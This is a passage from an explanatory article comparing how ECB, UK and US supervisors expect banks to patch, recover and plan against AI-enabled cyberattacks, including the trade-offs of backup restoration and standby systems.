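The third step is necessary because the protected copy of a program contains the same vulnerability as the original, so an intruder could break into the rebuilt system the same way. The ESAs therefore want firms to extend rapid patching to backup and recovery systems. If the intruder used a zero-day, the bank needs a compensating control before it can reconnect safely.

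The fifth step can be enormous. If the bank made its last copy at 2 a.m. and discovered the attack at 2 p.m., it is missing 12 hours of transactions, or six million at 500,000 an hour. If the intruder had been inside for weeks, the newest copies may also contain false data. The bank then has to choose between an older copy it trusts and a newer one that would leave fewer transactions to reconstruct.

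A separate standby system shortens the wait for customers, but the bank has to buy, patch and test a second set of technology that it may never need. People familiar with British supervisors' thinking told Reuters that such systems were expensive to build and maintain. They also said the authorities intended to work with the industry rather than introduce new requirements.

That fits what the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority had said in the spring. Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate*, reported that neither wanted to regulate AI in the sector, because the technology was moving so fast. Their joint statement of 15 May covered recovery only briefly. In the excerpt reposted by RegAlert, the authorities told firms to make sure they could recover quickly and referred them to practices published in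 October 2025.

In Britain, however, the Bank of England requires banks to prove, through stress tests and penetration tests, that they can patch faster and recover when things go wrong, Bailey wrote in July in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*. The Bank is also considering tests in which AI-enabled attacks disrupt several firms at once, according to UK Finance, the banking trade body. The Bank plans to consult on IT risks, including those from the most advanced AI models, so new rules may follow.

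Tests involving several firms are important because a bank's customers still can't send money if the bank restores its payment system while the payment network is down. Breeden asked for planning "end-to-end across the financial system" for this reason. The ECB also wants banks to tell customers to keep enough cash in case their bank is hit, Income Magazine reported.

### Plans, relief and recovery compared

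The three approaches overlap. The ECB gave banks some relief from routine work and asked them to improve their recovery. British supervisors also wanted banks to use advanced AI to find flaws and patch them faster, and one Reuters source said the banks were doing this well. The United States differed mainly in not setting formal expectations for banks.

Access to Mythos may explain part of the difference. In May the big American banks needed time to deal with their new findings. Eurozone banks had no such findings, so the ECB asked for measures that don't require the model.

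A written plan gives supervisors dates and names to check later. It can also become paperwork that changes little in practice, especially when the bank chooses its own targets. The ECB can reduce this risk by comparing the plans, as Buch promised to do. If one bank allows two days to install a type of patch and a similar bank allows three weeks, the ECB can ask the slower bank to explain the difference.

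Relief from examinations is easy to grant and works immediately, but it doesn't produce such a comparison. It makes most sense as a short break with a clear end date, followed by an examination of what the bank did with the time.

Of the three, only recovery helps after prevention has failed. A bank with a well-tested way to rebuild its systems can use it after an accident, such as a faulty patch, as well as after an attack. But restoring a clean backup can't undo a theft of data like the one in December, when intruders copied customers' details from the French bank BRED.

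JPMorgan faced two of these approaches at once. In the United States, regulators had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks, while its European unit had to send the ECB a plan with measures, resources and dates. American Banker suggested in July that American regulators might eventually make demands like those in the ECB's letter. In mid-October, two weeks before the European plans were due, the American regulators were still asking questions.
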